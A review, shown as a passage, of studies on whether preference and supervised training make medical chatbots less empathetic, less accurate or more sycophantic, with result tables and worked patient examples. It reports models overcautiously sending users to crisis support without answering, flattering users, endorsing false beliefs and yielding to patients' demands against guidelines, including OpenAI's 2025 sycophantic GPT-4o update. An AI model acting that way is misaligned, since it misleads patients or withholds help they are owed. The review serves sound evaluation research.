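| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 |

DPO produced the highest emotion score, but a prompt alone achieved most of that gain. SFT and KTO did no better than the prompt. EmoLLaMA scored only the intensity of the emotion, so an excessively reassuring reply could score well.

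Word overlap is also a weak measure of medical knowledge, because a correct answer can use different words. The published examples are more informative. One patient had burning pain and pins and needles in the feet and asked whether the nerve damage was reversible. The reply after SFT suggested a nerve problem, a neurologist, an MRI scan and two possible drugs. The reply after DPO called the patient's feelings understandable, offered an appointment and mentioned "potential treatments" without naming any. The second reply resembles those in Miao and colleagues' study that offered sympathy without an answer.

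The paper suggests that this happens because the soothing rewrite is consistently more comforting than the doctor's original reply but contains much the same medical information. DPO would therefore teach the model to use more comforting language, with little pressure to include more medical information.

The other methods made mistakes too. A patient who feared HIV after a condom broke had already tested negative several times over three months. After DPO, the model offered to prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk, although this treatment must begin within 72 hours of exposure. After SFT, it wrote that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV". A model this small makes such errors whatever its tone, so these examples can't show that DPO made it less safe.

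#### Rewarding empathy with scores

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning, with a judge's scores as the reward. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored higher than the others. This is close to preference training, except that the judge scored replies instead of choosing the better of two.

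For each prompt, the model first wrote a short analysis of the person's situation and emotions, then a reply. Another model gave separate scores for whether the analysis captured the person's point of view, the quality and warmth of the wording, and whether the reply met the person's unspoken need. The empathy reward was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. If a reply scored 1, 1 and 0.2, the ordinary average would be 0.73, but the harmonic mean would be 0.43. A friendly reply that misunderstood the person would therefore get a low empathy reward. The total reward also included a penalty for very long replies and a score for qualities such as clarity and accuracy.

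Training raised the model's empathy score on counselling questions from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on medical examination questions rose slightly, from 61% to 63%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29%, and the share of honest answers in a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs fell from 26% to 20%. The researchers trained one model once, so another run might produce different gains and losses.

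### Training on clinicians' own replies

Doctors and nurses answer many messages in a hurry, so one might expect a model that imitates them to lose empathy. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested models that draft replies for clinicians to edit. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3, Qwen3 and Aloe, a medical version of Llama 3, on 144,000 conversations from the patient portal of a rural American hospital system. Each model had about 8 billion parameters.

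The team worked with physicians and nurses to define eight themes that a good reply might contain, including empathy. They then trained a classifier to assign each sentence in a reply to a theme. The classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 for recognising empathy on a test of 50 sentences covering all the themes.

After SFT, the researchers trained each model further with DPO on 8,000 preference pairs, 1,000 for each theme. To make each pair, they started with a draft from an SFT model. A larger model then wrote one version with more material on a theme and another with that material removed. DPO trained the models to prefer the fuller version. For empathy, this is nearly the reverse of training for neutrality, because the models learned to avoid replies with the kind words removed.

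The table shows the percentage of replies that contained each theme. The model figures are averages over all three models and three sets of test messages.

| Theme | Clinicians | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
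| Medical planning | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |
| Logistics | 56% | 59% | 38% | 36% |
| Care coordination | 45% | 78% | 69% | 83% |
| Backup plans | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

After SFT, nearly every draft still contained an empathetic sentence, although the models were far less likely to explain a symptom or recommend a treatment. Empathy fell most when the original models, with no further training, were given five similar past messages and the clinicians' replies. Only 77% of those drafts contained empathy.

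After SFT, the models expressed empathy more often than clinicians did, probably because a model tends to produce the most typical reply. If four out of five clinicians begin with a courtesy, the model may begin with one nearly every time.

#### What counted as empathy

Seegmiller and colleagues' theme is broader than expressed empathy. It includes acknowledging the patient's problem and encouraging their efforts, but also asking for patience and thanking the patient. "Thank you for reaching out" would count, even though it shows no understanding of what the patient wrote.

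The clinicians themselves used stock phrases. One replied to messages about weakness, seasonal allergies and itchy eyes with almost the same sentence, saying they were sorry about "these troubling symptoms". Another went straight to questions when answering the message about allergies. A model that learned from the first clinician would score higher for empathy than one that learned from the second, but it might be no better at responding to a patient's fear.

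The study also reports an F1 score for how well drafts matched clinicians' replies on each theme. For empathy, the score reflects how often a draft included it when the clinician did and how often a draft added it when the clinician did not. On real portal messages, the models scored 0.88 before training, 0.88 after SFT and 0.89 after DPO.

A simple rule would match these high scores. Clinicians included empathy in 81% of these replies. A program that always wrote "Thank you for your message" would include empathy every time a clinician did, and be right 81% of the time. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.81 / (1 + 0.81), or about 0.89. The models may therefore have learned to add a courtesy to every reply without learning when a patient needs one.

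Under a stricter measure, a draft had to contain something close enough to the clinician's own empathetic sentence that the clinician would not need to rewrite it. The models met this standard for only about 30% of such sentences, with little difference between training methods. Another clinician's reply did no better, so the low figure partly reflects personal style. When three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, only 53% of the messages received empathy from all three, even though the response form had a separate box for it.

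#### Losing a different kind of caution

SFT, which trained the model to imitate busy clinicians, kept the polite phrases but nearly eliminated backup plans. These plans tell a patient what to do if things get worse, and they are one of the most useful forms of caution. For the man with the flutter, a backup plan would be advice to call an ambulance if he faints or has chest pain. Backup plans appeared in 18% of drafts before training and 2% afterwards.

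DPO brought backup plans back to 25% of drafts without reducing empathy. This suggests that a model can learn to give more warnings and still acknowledge the patient. The evidence is limited, though, because DPO rewarded empathy in a separate set of pairs. Without those pairs, the added warnings might have replaced the kind words. The researchers didn't count hedges.

#### An earlier experiment with clinicians' replies

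Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Responses to Patient Messages*, asked physicians to judge the effect of similar training. They used SFT to make two versions of LLaMA-65B, a now outdated model. CLAIR-Short learned from about 499,000 replies that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had sent to patients. CLAIR-Long learned from the same replies plus 5,000 from a medical website, which ChatGPT had rewritten to be more informative and empathetic.

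Four primary care physicians read replies to ten messages without knowing who or what had written them, and rated how much they agreed that each reply "expresses appropriate empathy given the question". The typical rating was neutral for CLAIR-Short and for the clinicians' actual replies, but the physicians tended to agree for CLAIR-Long and ChatGPT. The difference between CLAIR-Long and CLAIR-Short was statistically significant.

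The rewritten replies made up about 1% of the medical training examples, but their median length was 1,243 characters, compared with 162 for the replies from Vanderbilt. A small number of long, kind examples may be enough to change a model's manner, although length alone could have raised the ratings. The study had no ratings for LLaMA-65B before the medical training, so it can't show whether training on clinicians' replies made the model's own replies colder or left them unchanged.

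The neutral ratings are compatible with the high percentages that Seegmiller and colleagues found, because Liu and colleagues measured perceived empathy while Seegmiller and colleagues measured whether a certain kind of sentence was present. When a patient suspected a bladder infection, the clinician advised a clinic visit for a urine test. CLAIR-Short's reply began with "I'm sorry you are not feeling well" and then arranged the same test. A classifier would mark that reply as containing empathy, but a physician could still consider one stock sentence too little for many messages.

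### Training on a chatbot's old answers

A model can also become colder when nobody intends to change its tone. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* demonstrated this with 15,870 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of exchanges that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. The researchers prepared three versions of the same conversations:

- Tone unchanged: ChatGPT's original answers.
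- Warm: the same answers rewritten in the voice of a caring friend.
- Adaptive: answers rewritten to suit the request, with a direct tone for facts, a firm one for correcting mistakes, a professional one for medical and other high-stakes subjects, and a warm one for emotional messages.

The study used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train three models on each version of the conversations. The design responds to earlier research that found warm models less reliable. Because that research trained models on warm rewrites, the lower reliability could have come from either the warmth or the conversations. Training on the unchanged answers shows the effect of the conversations alone.

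GPT-4o scored the models' replies to mental health questions for empathy from 1 to 5. Its instructions were not to give a high score to a generic suggestion to talk to a professional unless it also felt warm. The researchers also tested the models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams and on open-ended questions that require medical reasoning.

| Model | Test | Before training | Tone unchanged | Warm | Adaptive |
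|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Counselling empathy | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical examinations | 59% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical reasoning | 43% | 42% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | Counselling empathy | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | Medical examinations | 66% | 63% | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen3 8B | Medical reasoning | 49% | 37% | 35% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Counselling empathy | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 | 3.32 |
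| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Medical examinations | 68% | 58% | 59% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Medical reasoning | 47% | 37% | 37% | 36% |

Training on unchanged answers lowered every model's empathy score, Qwen's the most. Training on warm answers to the same requests gave scores about one point higher than training on unchanged ones, so the tone of the examples mattered. The adaptive version raised scores only slightly above the unchanged one, probably because few of the requests were emotional enough to receive a warm answer.

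The three results are not fully independent, because the DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen3 8B. The counselling test also had only 100 different questions, some of which appeared several times.

#### Why this does not test preference training

The fall in empathy came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which no judge compared replies or rewarded caution. The researchers sampled conversations equally from six categories, including technical, creative and factual requests, and most had nothing to do with medicine.

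The developers of these models had already trained them to be helpful assistants, and Llama 3.1's training included preference data. Further SFT on ChatGPT's answers may have replaced part of their existing manner with an older chatbot's. If the newer models were more empathetic than ChatGPT had been in 2023, imitating it would lower their scores. The result could therefore occur even if earlier preference training had made the models warmer.

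The prompt may also have contributed. Before training, Llama's scores on ten of the eleven tests match its scores under the study's minimal prompt, which ruled out emotional language, so the researchers apparently also used that prompt here. A model that learned to follow the prompt more closely would then seem less empathetic, even if its replies without the prompt were just as kind as before.

#### Warmth and reliability

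The same experiment helps separate the effects of warmth from those of further training. On the medical tests, Qwen and DeepSeek mostly lost accuracy regardless of the tone of their training answers. The warm and unchanged versions never differed by more than two percentage points, which could be due to chance with 500 examination questions and 700 reasoning questions.

Results on other subjects varied more. DeepSeek's accuracy in mathematics fell from 82% to 55% after fine-tuning on unchanged answers and to 59% after fine-tuning on warm ones. Llama's fell from 39% to 25% with unchanged answers but rose to 41% with warm ones. On general knowledge, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored four points below the versions trained on unchanged answers, while the warm version of DeepSeek scored nine points above. Training on warm answers therefore did not consistently lower accuracy relative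 to training on unchanged ones in this experiment.

The paper attributes most of the losses to a mismatch between the training conversations, which often had several turns, and the tests, which were single questions. To check this, the researchers built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers, one warm throughout and the other in a tone suited to each subject. In the second set, 29% of the answers were professional, mostly on medicine, and 17% were warm, all on mental health.

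Accuracy generally held up better. With warm answers, DeepSeek kept its 82% in mathematics and scored 66% on medical examinations, close to its original 68%. This supports the idea of a mismatch but doesn't prove it, because the new set was also smaller and used answers from a newer model. The new set also had no consistently neutral version, so the results don't separate the effect of tone from that of the examples.

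Mixing tones did little harm to empathy in counselling. The table compares the two versions.

| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.95 | 3.56 | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 3.58 |

Qwen's score on the counselling test fell even after training on warm answers. The researchers then used six other automated judges, including their own classifier. Across the three models, these judges scored the warm version above both the original model and the mixed version in 17 of 18 comparisons. Training on warm answers therefore probably increases empathy, and the counselling test is too narrow to detect it reliably.

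The professional answers did not improve the models' scores on medical examinations. The three models scored 55%, 64% and 64% when fine-tuned on answers with mixed tones, and 59%, 68% and 66% when fine-tuned on warm answers. On medical reasoning, the mixed version did slightly better in two of the three models. These results alone are not a strong enough reason for a developer to remove warmth from medical replies.

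But the experiment did not measure empathy in ordinary medical replies, where the professional tone would have had its main effect. A model might respond kindly to someone with depression but coldly to the man with the flutter, because his message looks like a medical question. An average score on counselling questions would not show this difference.

### Training for caution

Researchers have also used DPO and KTO to train medical models for safety. They usually measure how many harmful requests a model catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly refuses. These measures don't capture empathy, because a curt refusal counts the same as a kind one.

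Safety training of this kind also covers only part of cautious neutrality, because it can change how often a model refuses without changing how it hedges or refers patients to a doctor. The man with the flutter asks for nothing harmful, so the model should answer him both before and after the training. Refusal rates don't measure whether that answer still acknowledges his father's death.

No published experiment appears to have trained a medical model towards hedged, neutral replies and measured expressed empathy before and after. The closest studies each lack part of this design. *Empathy by Design* rewarded restraint only in replies that were also kind. Seegmiller and colleagues rewarded backup plans alongside empathy. The professional medical answers in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* came from SFT, and the study did not test empathy in medical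 replies. The loss of warmth in the worked example with hedged and unhedged replies is therefore still a prediction that nobody has tested on real patients' messages.

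## Does training for warmth make medical answers less accurate?

If kinder replies contain more mistakes, some loss of empathy might be justified for the sake of accuracy. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models to be warmer, and all five then gave more wrong answers, including to medical questions. They used SFT without preference training, and they measured warmth, which is broader than expressed empathy.

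### Five models trained to be warmer

The researchers took 1,617 ShareGPT conversations containing 3,667 ChatGPT replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewrites. The models' scores rose on SocioT Warmth, a measure that is unreliable for short replies, but human raters also found the trained models warmer.

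The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions from four sets. Three sets supplied 500 questions each: TriviaQA on general knowledge, TruthfulQA on common misconceptions, and MedQA from medical examinations. The fourth had 125 requests involving conspiracy theories. The researchers reworded the medical questions to sound more like messages, with openings such as "My brother, a 15-year-old", and asked for answers in free text. GPT-4o marked the answers. Refusing was correct for conspiracy theories, but refusals didn't count in the other sets, so declining a medical question didn't lower a model's score.

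Warm models made more errors on all four question sets. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After allowing for differences between models and question sets, the average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for any of the four sets, so that range must describe particular models or kinds of message.

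For medicine, the result means about nine more wrong answers per hundred questions. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, gives an example. Most models correctly reject the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". That opening is friendly but doesn't respond to anyone's feelings, so it shows warmth without expressed empathy.

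### Sadness and mistaken beliefs

The researchers then added a personal sentence to each question. It expressed an emotion ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"), described the user's relationship with the model, or said how much the answer mattered. In other versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
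|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| How much the answer mattered | 7.42 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap more than any other emotion tested. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The researchers did not test fear, which the man with the fluttering heart feels. The figures are averages over all four question sets, so the effect of sadness on medical answers alone could be larger or smaller.

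Only about four of the 11 points for false beliefs come from a greater tendency to agree with the user, because warm models in the same analysis already made 6.8 points more errors when the user added nothing. The original models also made more mistakes when users suggested wrong answers, so warmth training strengthened an existing weakness.

### Checking for other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth training had made the models less capable in general or removed their safeguards. Warm and original models did about equally well on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

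Reply length explained very little of the effect of warmth training. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and longer replies had slightly fewer errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important check was training Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o in the opposite direction, on the same ChatGPT replies rewritten in a "cold" style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

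The cold style was direct, unlike cautious neutrality, so the result gives no reason to think that hedged replies are more accurate.

GPT-4o is also a weaker test than Qwen and Llama. The researchers used identical settings for warm and cold training on those two open models, but they trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate because training was unstable. The lower rate might itself preserve accuracy, whatever the tone. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had cold versions of only Qwen and Llama, and the published paper added the cold GPT-4o.

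### Was it the warmth or the conversations?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* challenges this explanation. Its models also lost accuracy after training on ChatGPT's unchanged replies, so some of the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth may come from the training conversations themselves.

Both teams used the same four sources of questions, but the second team scored the conspiracy-theory requests for honesty instead of accuracy. The table therefore covers only the other three sources and shows how much the error rate rose in each experiment. The last two columns are averages over three models, calculated from the published scores.

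| Question set | 1,617 warm conversations | 15,870 unchanged conversations | 15,870 warm conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

In the larger experiment, training on warm replies reduced accuracy no more on average than training on unchanged ones. Taken alone, this result suggests that retraining itself caused nearly all of the loss. But the experiments differ in several ways that could explain why their results disagree.

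| | Cold rewriting | Unchanged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Models | Qwen 32B, Llama 70B, GPT-4o | Three models with 8 billion parameters |
| Medical questions | Examination questions answered in free text | Multiple-choice examination questions and free-text reasoning |
| Emotional messages | Included | Not included for these versions |
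| Errors after control training | Similar or lower | Mostly higher |

To isolate the effect of tone, training on unchanged replies is a better baseline than training on cold ones, because rewriting replies in a cold style also changes their tone. Suppose that training on old conversations lowers a model's score by five points, but learning to answer briefly and directly raises it by five. The cold model's score would stay the same, so it would not show the harm from training on the conversations. Llama 70B's improvement after cold training suggests that a terse style can help on these tests.

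However, the team that used unchanged replies trained its models on ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, at twice the learning rate that study used for its open models. The team's models were also small, and small models may forget more when retrained. The results therefore don't show that 1,617 unchanged conversations would have harmed a model such as Llama 70B.

Question format also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test but a clear loss in free-text answers. The other team used multiple choice for MedQA and TruthfulQA, where a warm manner has little chance to affect the answer. But it tested medical reasoning with free text, and the warm and unchanged versions scored about the same. That is the best evidence that warmth itself did little harm to medical answers in these small models.

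The larger experiment provides less evidence about sycophancy. Its test measured how often models chose the user's stated view on opinion questions about philosophy, language research and politics. The original models already did so in 94% to 96% of cases, which left little room for warmth training to increase the rate. Those questions also have no agreed answer, so they don't test whether a model would correct a patient's mistaken belief about a drug.

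The objection therefore weakens the claim that warmth caused the whole 8.6-point rise on MedQA, but it does little to explain the larger gaps for sad or mistaken users. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train the same larger models on warm, cold and unchanged versions of the same conversations, then test all three with emotional messages and false beliefs, which neither team did.

### Warmth without any training

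A system prompt can make a model warmer without changing its training, so the training conversations can't cause any resulting loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their warmth instructions to the original versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning, but when users stated false beliefs, it still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

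*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* tested the same instructions to write like the user's closest friend, alongside several other prompts. The table shows four of them. GPT-4o rated counselling empathy on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and prompt | Medical examinations | Medical reasoning | Counselling empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, minimal | 75.6% | 60.9% | 3.67 |
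| GPT-4o mini, extreme empathy | 74.4% | 62.1% | 4.73 |
| GPT-4o mini, close friend | 73.2% | 63.3% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o mini, selective empathy | 76.2% | 61.9% | 3.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, minimal | 55.0% | 43.4% | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extreme empathy | 51.6% | 33.7% | 4.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, close friend | 42.6% | 21.7% | 4.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, selective empathy | 61.8% | 46.0% | 3.64 |

The close-friend prompt halved Llama's accuracy in medical reasoning, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose slightly. Warm instructions can evidently make a weak model much less accurate while doing almost no harm to a stronger model's accuracy.

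Llama's results also suggest that empathy was not the main problem. The extreme-empathy and close-friend prompts raised its empathy score by almost the same amount, but the close-friend prompt lowered its medical reasoning accuracy by more than twice as much. The close-friend prompt's instruction to be chatty, or the prompt's length, may have distracted the model more than an instruction to acknowledge feelings did.

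Neither model lost medical accuracy with the selective-empathy prompt, which reserved warmth for emotional messages and asked for direct correction of mistakes. However, most of the medical questions expressed no feelings, so the model could follow the prompt by answering plainly. The prompt also made GPT-4o mini less empathetic in counselling, where the conversations were about feelings. The paper suggests that the model overapplied the instruction to avoid unnecessary warmth.

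### Medical questions with emotion added

The same team built a test called EMOFACT to see whether a model can still answer correctly when a message mixes facts and feelings, as real patients' messages do. It takes 1,664 questions from ten sets and adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, without changing the correct answer. This gives eight emotional versions of each question, or 13,312 in total.

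The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B before and after SFT on the smaller set of 4,803 examples. The training answers were either all warm or written in a tone suited to the subject. Accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of the six cases.

| Model | Version | Without added emotion | With added emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 43% | 29% |
| Llama | Warm throughout | 53% | 49% |
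| Llama | Tone suited to the subject | 50% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | Original | 51% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | Warm throughout | 51% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | Tone suited to the subject | 44% | 47% |

Warmth training did not make the models more sensitive to emotion here. The original Llama lost 14 points, while the warm version lost four. This may be partly because the training data included 500 medical reasoning questions, so the trained versions had already been trained on this kind of task.

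Almost all of the original Llama's loss in accuracy came from messages that ended with the emotional sentence. Its accuracy was 42% when that sentence came first and 17% when it came last. Desperate and angry sentences lowered accuracy the most, and happy ones the least. The researchers observed that Llama sometimes directed the user to crisis support and left the medical question unanswered. These replies were too cautious, and they resemble the ones in Miao and colleagues' study that offered sympathy without an answer.

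Some of the emotional sentences would worry any reader. One describes drowning in despair, and a doctor who read it after a question about a rash might also put the question aside. The sentences were unrelated to the questions, whereas the man with the flutter is frightened about the thing he is asking about. EMOFACT also scored only accuracy, so its results don't show whether a reply acknowledged the emotion too.

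Llama's large drop is the only clear medical effect. The medical reasoning results come from only 100 original questions, so most of the changes of three to six points could be due to chance. On multiple-choice medical exams, with 200 original questions, no version's score changed by more than four points, and two improved.

Emotion didn't always make the models worse. It made all six versions more honest, by 5 to 24 points, in a test that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models. Perhaps sadness makes a model more agreeable only when the user also asks for reassurance about a fact, but neither team tested this.

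### Acknowledging a fear without agreeing with a belief

Much of the apparent conflict between warmth and accuracy disappears if a reply addresses a patient's feelings and beliefs separately. Suppose the man with the flutter writes, "I read that coughing hard can stop a heart attack. I'm terrified of going like my dad, so if it happens at night I'll cough and see the doctor in the morning."

A good reply would be: "After losing your dad that way, of course you want something you can do at once. But coughing won't stop a heart attack, and waiting until morning could be fatal. If you have chest pain, faint or struggle to breathe, call an ambulance immediately."

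The first sentence acknowledges his fear and his wish to be prepared, and the next rejects his belief and his plan. A slightly different wording, such as "It makes sense to have a plan like that," would sound just as kind but would endorse something dangerous.

Readers don't seem to need agreement to find a reply warm. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated the warmth of replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. The critical replies seemed the least warm. Warmth peaked at a middle level, where the reply offered validation but kept a balanced analysis, and more flattery generally didn't raise it. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where perceived warmth rose again for the most sycophantic replies. A frightened patient may react differently from a study participant.

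Researchers also have to distinguish sycophancy from ordinary ignorance. A model that learned the coughing myth as fact would make the same mistake with a patient who never mentioned it. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) therefore counts a case as clinical sycophancy only if the model first gives the right diagnosis and then abandons it under pressure. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests nine models with simulated patients who hold beliefs of varying strength, and compares them with two kinds of patient who hold no belief.

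### How often models give in to patients

Models can change their answers under pressure even without training for warmth. *MedPRESS* (2026), a multi-turn test of medical sycophancy, cites a 2023 experiment in which models changed their answers 46% of the time after simple pushback such as "Are you sure?", which is milder than the pushback patients often give.

*SycoEval-EM* simulated this in emergency care by having Gemini 2.5 Flash play a patient who demanded something that guidelines advise against: opioids for recent back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. The patient used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear or citing a supposed study, and kept pressing for ten exchanges. Nineteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the doctor in 75 encounters each, for a total of 1,425.

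The doctor's instructions included the relevant guideline and a request to communicate empathetically, so a model that agreed to the patient's demand was going against a guideline it had been given. Three of the nineteen models, again including Gemini 2.5 Flash, also served as judges and decided by majority vote whether the doctor had given in. Leaving Gemini off the panel changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts. Two physicians checked 95 conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the panel's verdicts, with kappas of 0.957 and 0.936.

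Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in to patients' requests, while Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 gave in 17% of the time overall, refusing every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreeing to 52% of those for a CT scan. Across all models, patients got the scan in 44% of encounters, antibiotics in 38% and opioids in 27%. The researchers suggest that models resist more when the harm is immediate and well known. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual rates are out of date.

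Expressing fear worked about as often as the other tactics, in 36% of encounters compared with 35% to 39%. The study had no calm patient who made the request once and accepted the answer, so it can't show how much difference fear makes compared with no pressure.

The two models that never gave in had the same instruction to be empathetic as the rest, so the instruction doesn't force a model to comply. Because the researchers did not measure empathy, we can't tell whether these two models refused kindly or coldly. The judges and the physicians each labeled at most about 1% of the checked conversations as dismissive refusals, but a refusal that isn't dismissive can still express no empathy.

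The physicians also found that the doctor had avoided or deflected the request in 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations, while the panel of model judges found no such cases. A developer who relied on similar judges could miss a model that had learned to respond to pressure with vague answers.

### Preference training against sycophancy

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used preference training to make models less sycophantic in conversations with autistic children. The models followed applied behaviour analysis, a form of therapy in which the therapist gives an instruction and rewards correct responses. After a mistake, the therapist should respond neutrally, help by repeating or simplifying the instruction, and avoid praise that might reinforce the error.

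Suppose the therapist asks which animal barks and the child answers "a cat". Replying "Yes, cats are lovely!" would be sycophantic, and so would following the child if they changed the subject. A better reply would be "Listen again. Which animal says woof?"

The researchers first used SFT to train three models on real therapy conversations. They then created pairs of replies, one sycophantic and one not, that otherwise differed as little as possible. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing. The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy on the test set, as judged by a human expert.

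| Version | Llama3-Chinese 8B | Yi-1.5 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| After SFT | 60% | 65% | 57% |
| After SFT and DPO | 80% | 81% | 88% |
| After SFT and TD-DPO | 89% | 91% | 93% |

Ordinary DPO worked, but it nearly doubled the length of Qwen's replies on the test set, from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and raised the rate of repeated four-token sequences from 1% to 4%. Lai and colleagues attribute these side effects to DPO treating every token alike, so that it also disturbs wording that the preferred and rejected replies share.

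TD-DPO changes the weight of each token in the rejected reply. In the DPO loss, it replaces log π(y⁻ | x) with:

w₁ log π(t₁ | x) + w₂ log π(t₂ | x, t₁) + …

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the rejected reply, and the same weights apply to the reference model. In the best-performing setting, tokens that occur only in the rejected reply have a weight of 2 and tokens that both replies share have a weight of 0.5, so training concentrates on the sycophantic words. With this method, Qwen's replies averaged 7.8 tokens, and repetition stayed at 0.3%.

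These weights could preserve or reduce expressed empathy, depending on the preference pairs. If both replies to the man with the flutter acknowledged his father's death and only the rejected one endorsed coughing, TD-DPO would do little to discourage the acknowledgement. If only the rejected reply acknowledged the death, TD-DPO would discourage the acknowledgement more strongly than ordinary DPO does.

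The study did not measure which of these happened. Its preferred replies are deliberately neutral towards mistakes, and one of its examples of sycophancy is an empathetic reply by GPT-4o. Three clinicians rated 50 conversations in which GPT-4o played the child. They scored the models on eight qualities, including adherence to the therapy, fluency and harmlessness, and gave the TD-DPO model the best overall score. None of the eight qualities was empathy, so a model could have become less warm towards a distressed child without its score falling.

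## Have deployed chatbots become colder as they became more cautious?

OpenAI has tried to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and some users complained that the result was cold. The company's announcements describe several changes of tone between April 2025 and October 2026, but they focus mostly on warmth and much less on expressed empathy.

### From too agreeable to too cold

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

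Preference training probably contributed. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In this case, training on users' preferences pushed the model towards emotional support and away from neutrality. OpenAI reported no measure of expressed empathy, so the replies may have shown more understanding or merely more agreement.

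The company's tests missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy. A developer that doesn't track expressed empathy could miss its loss in the same way.

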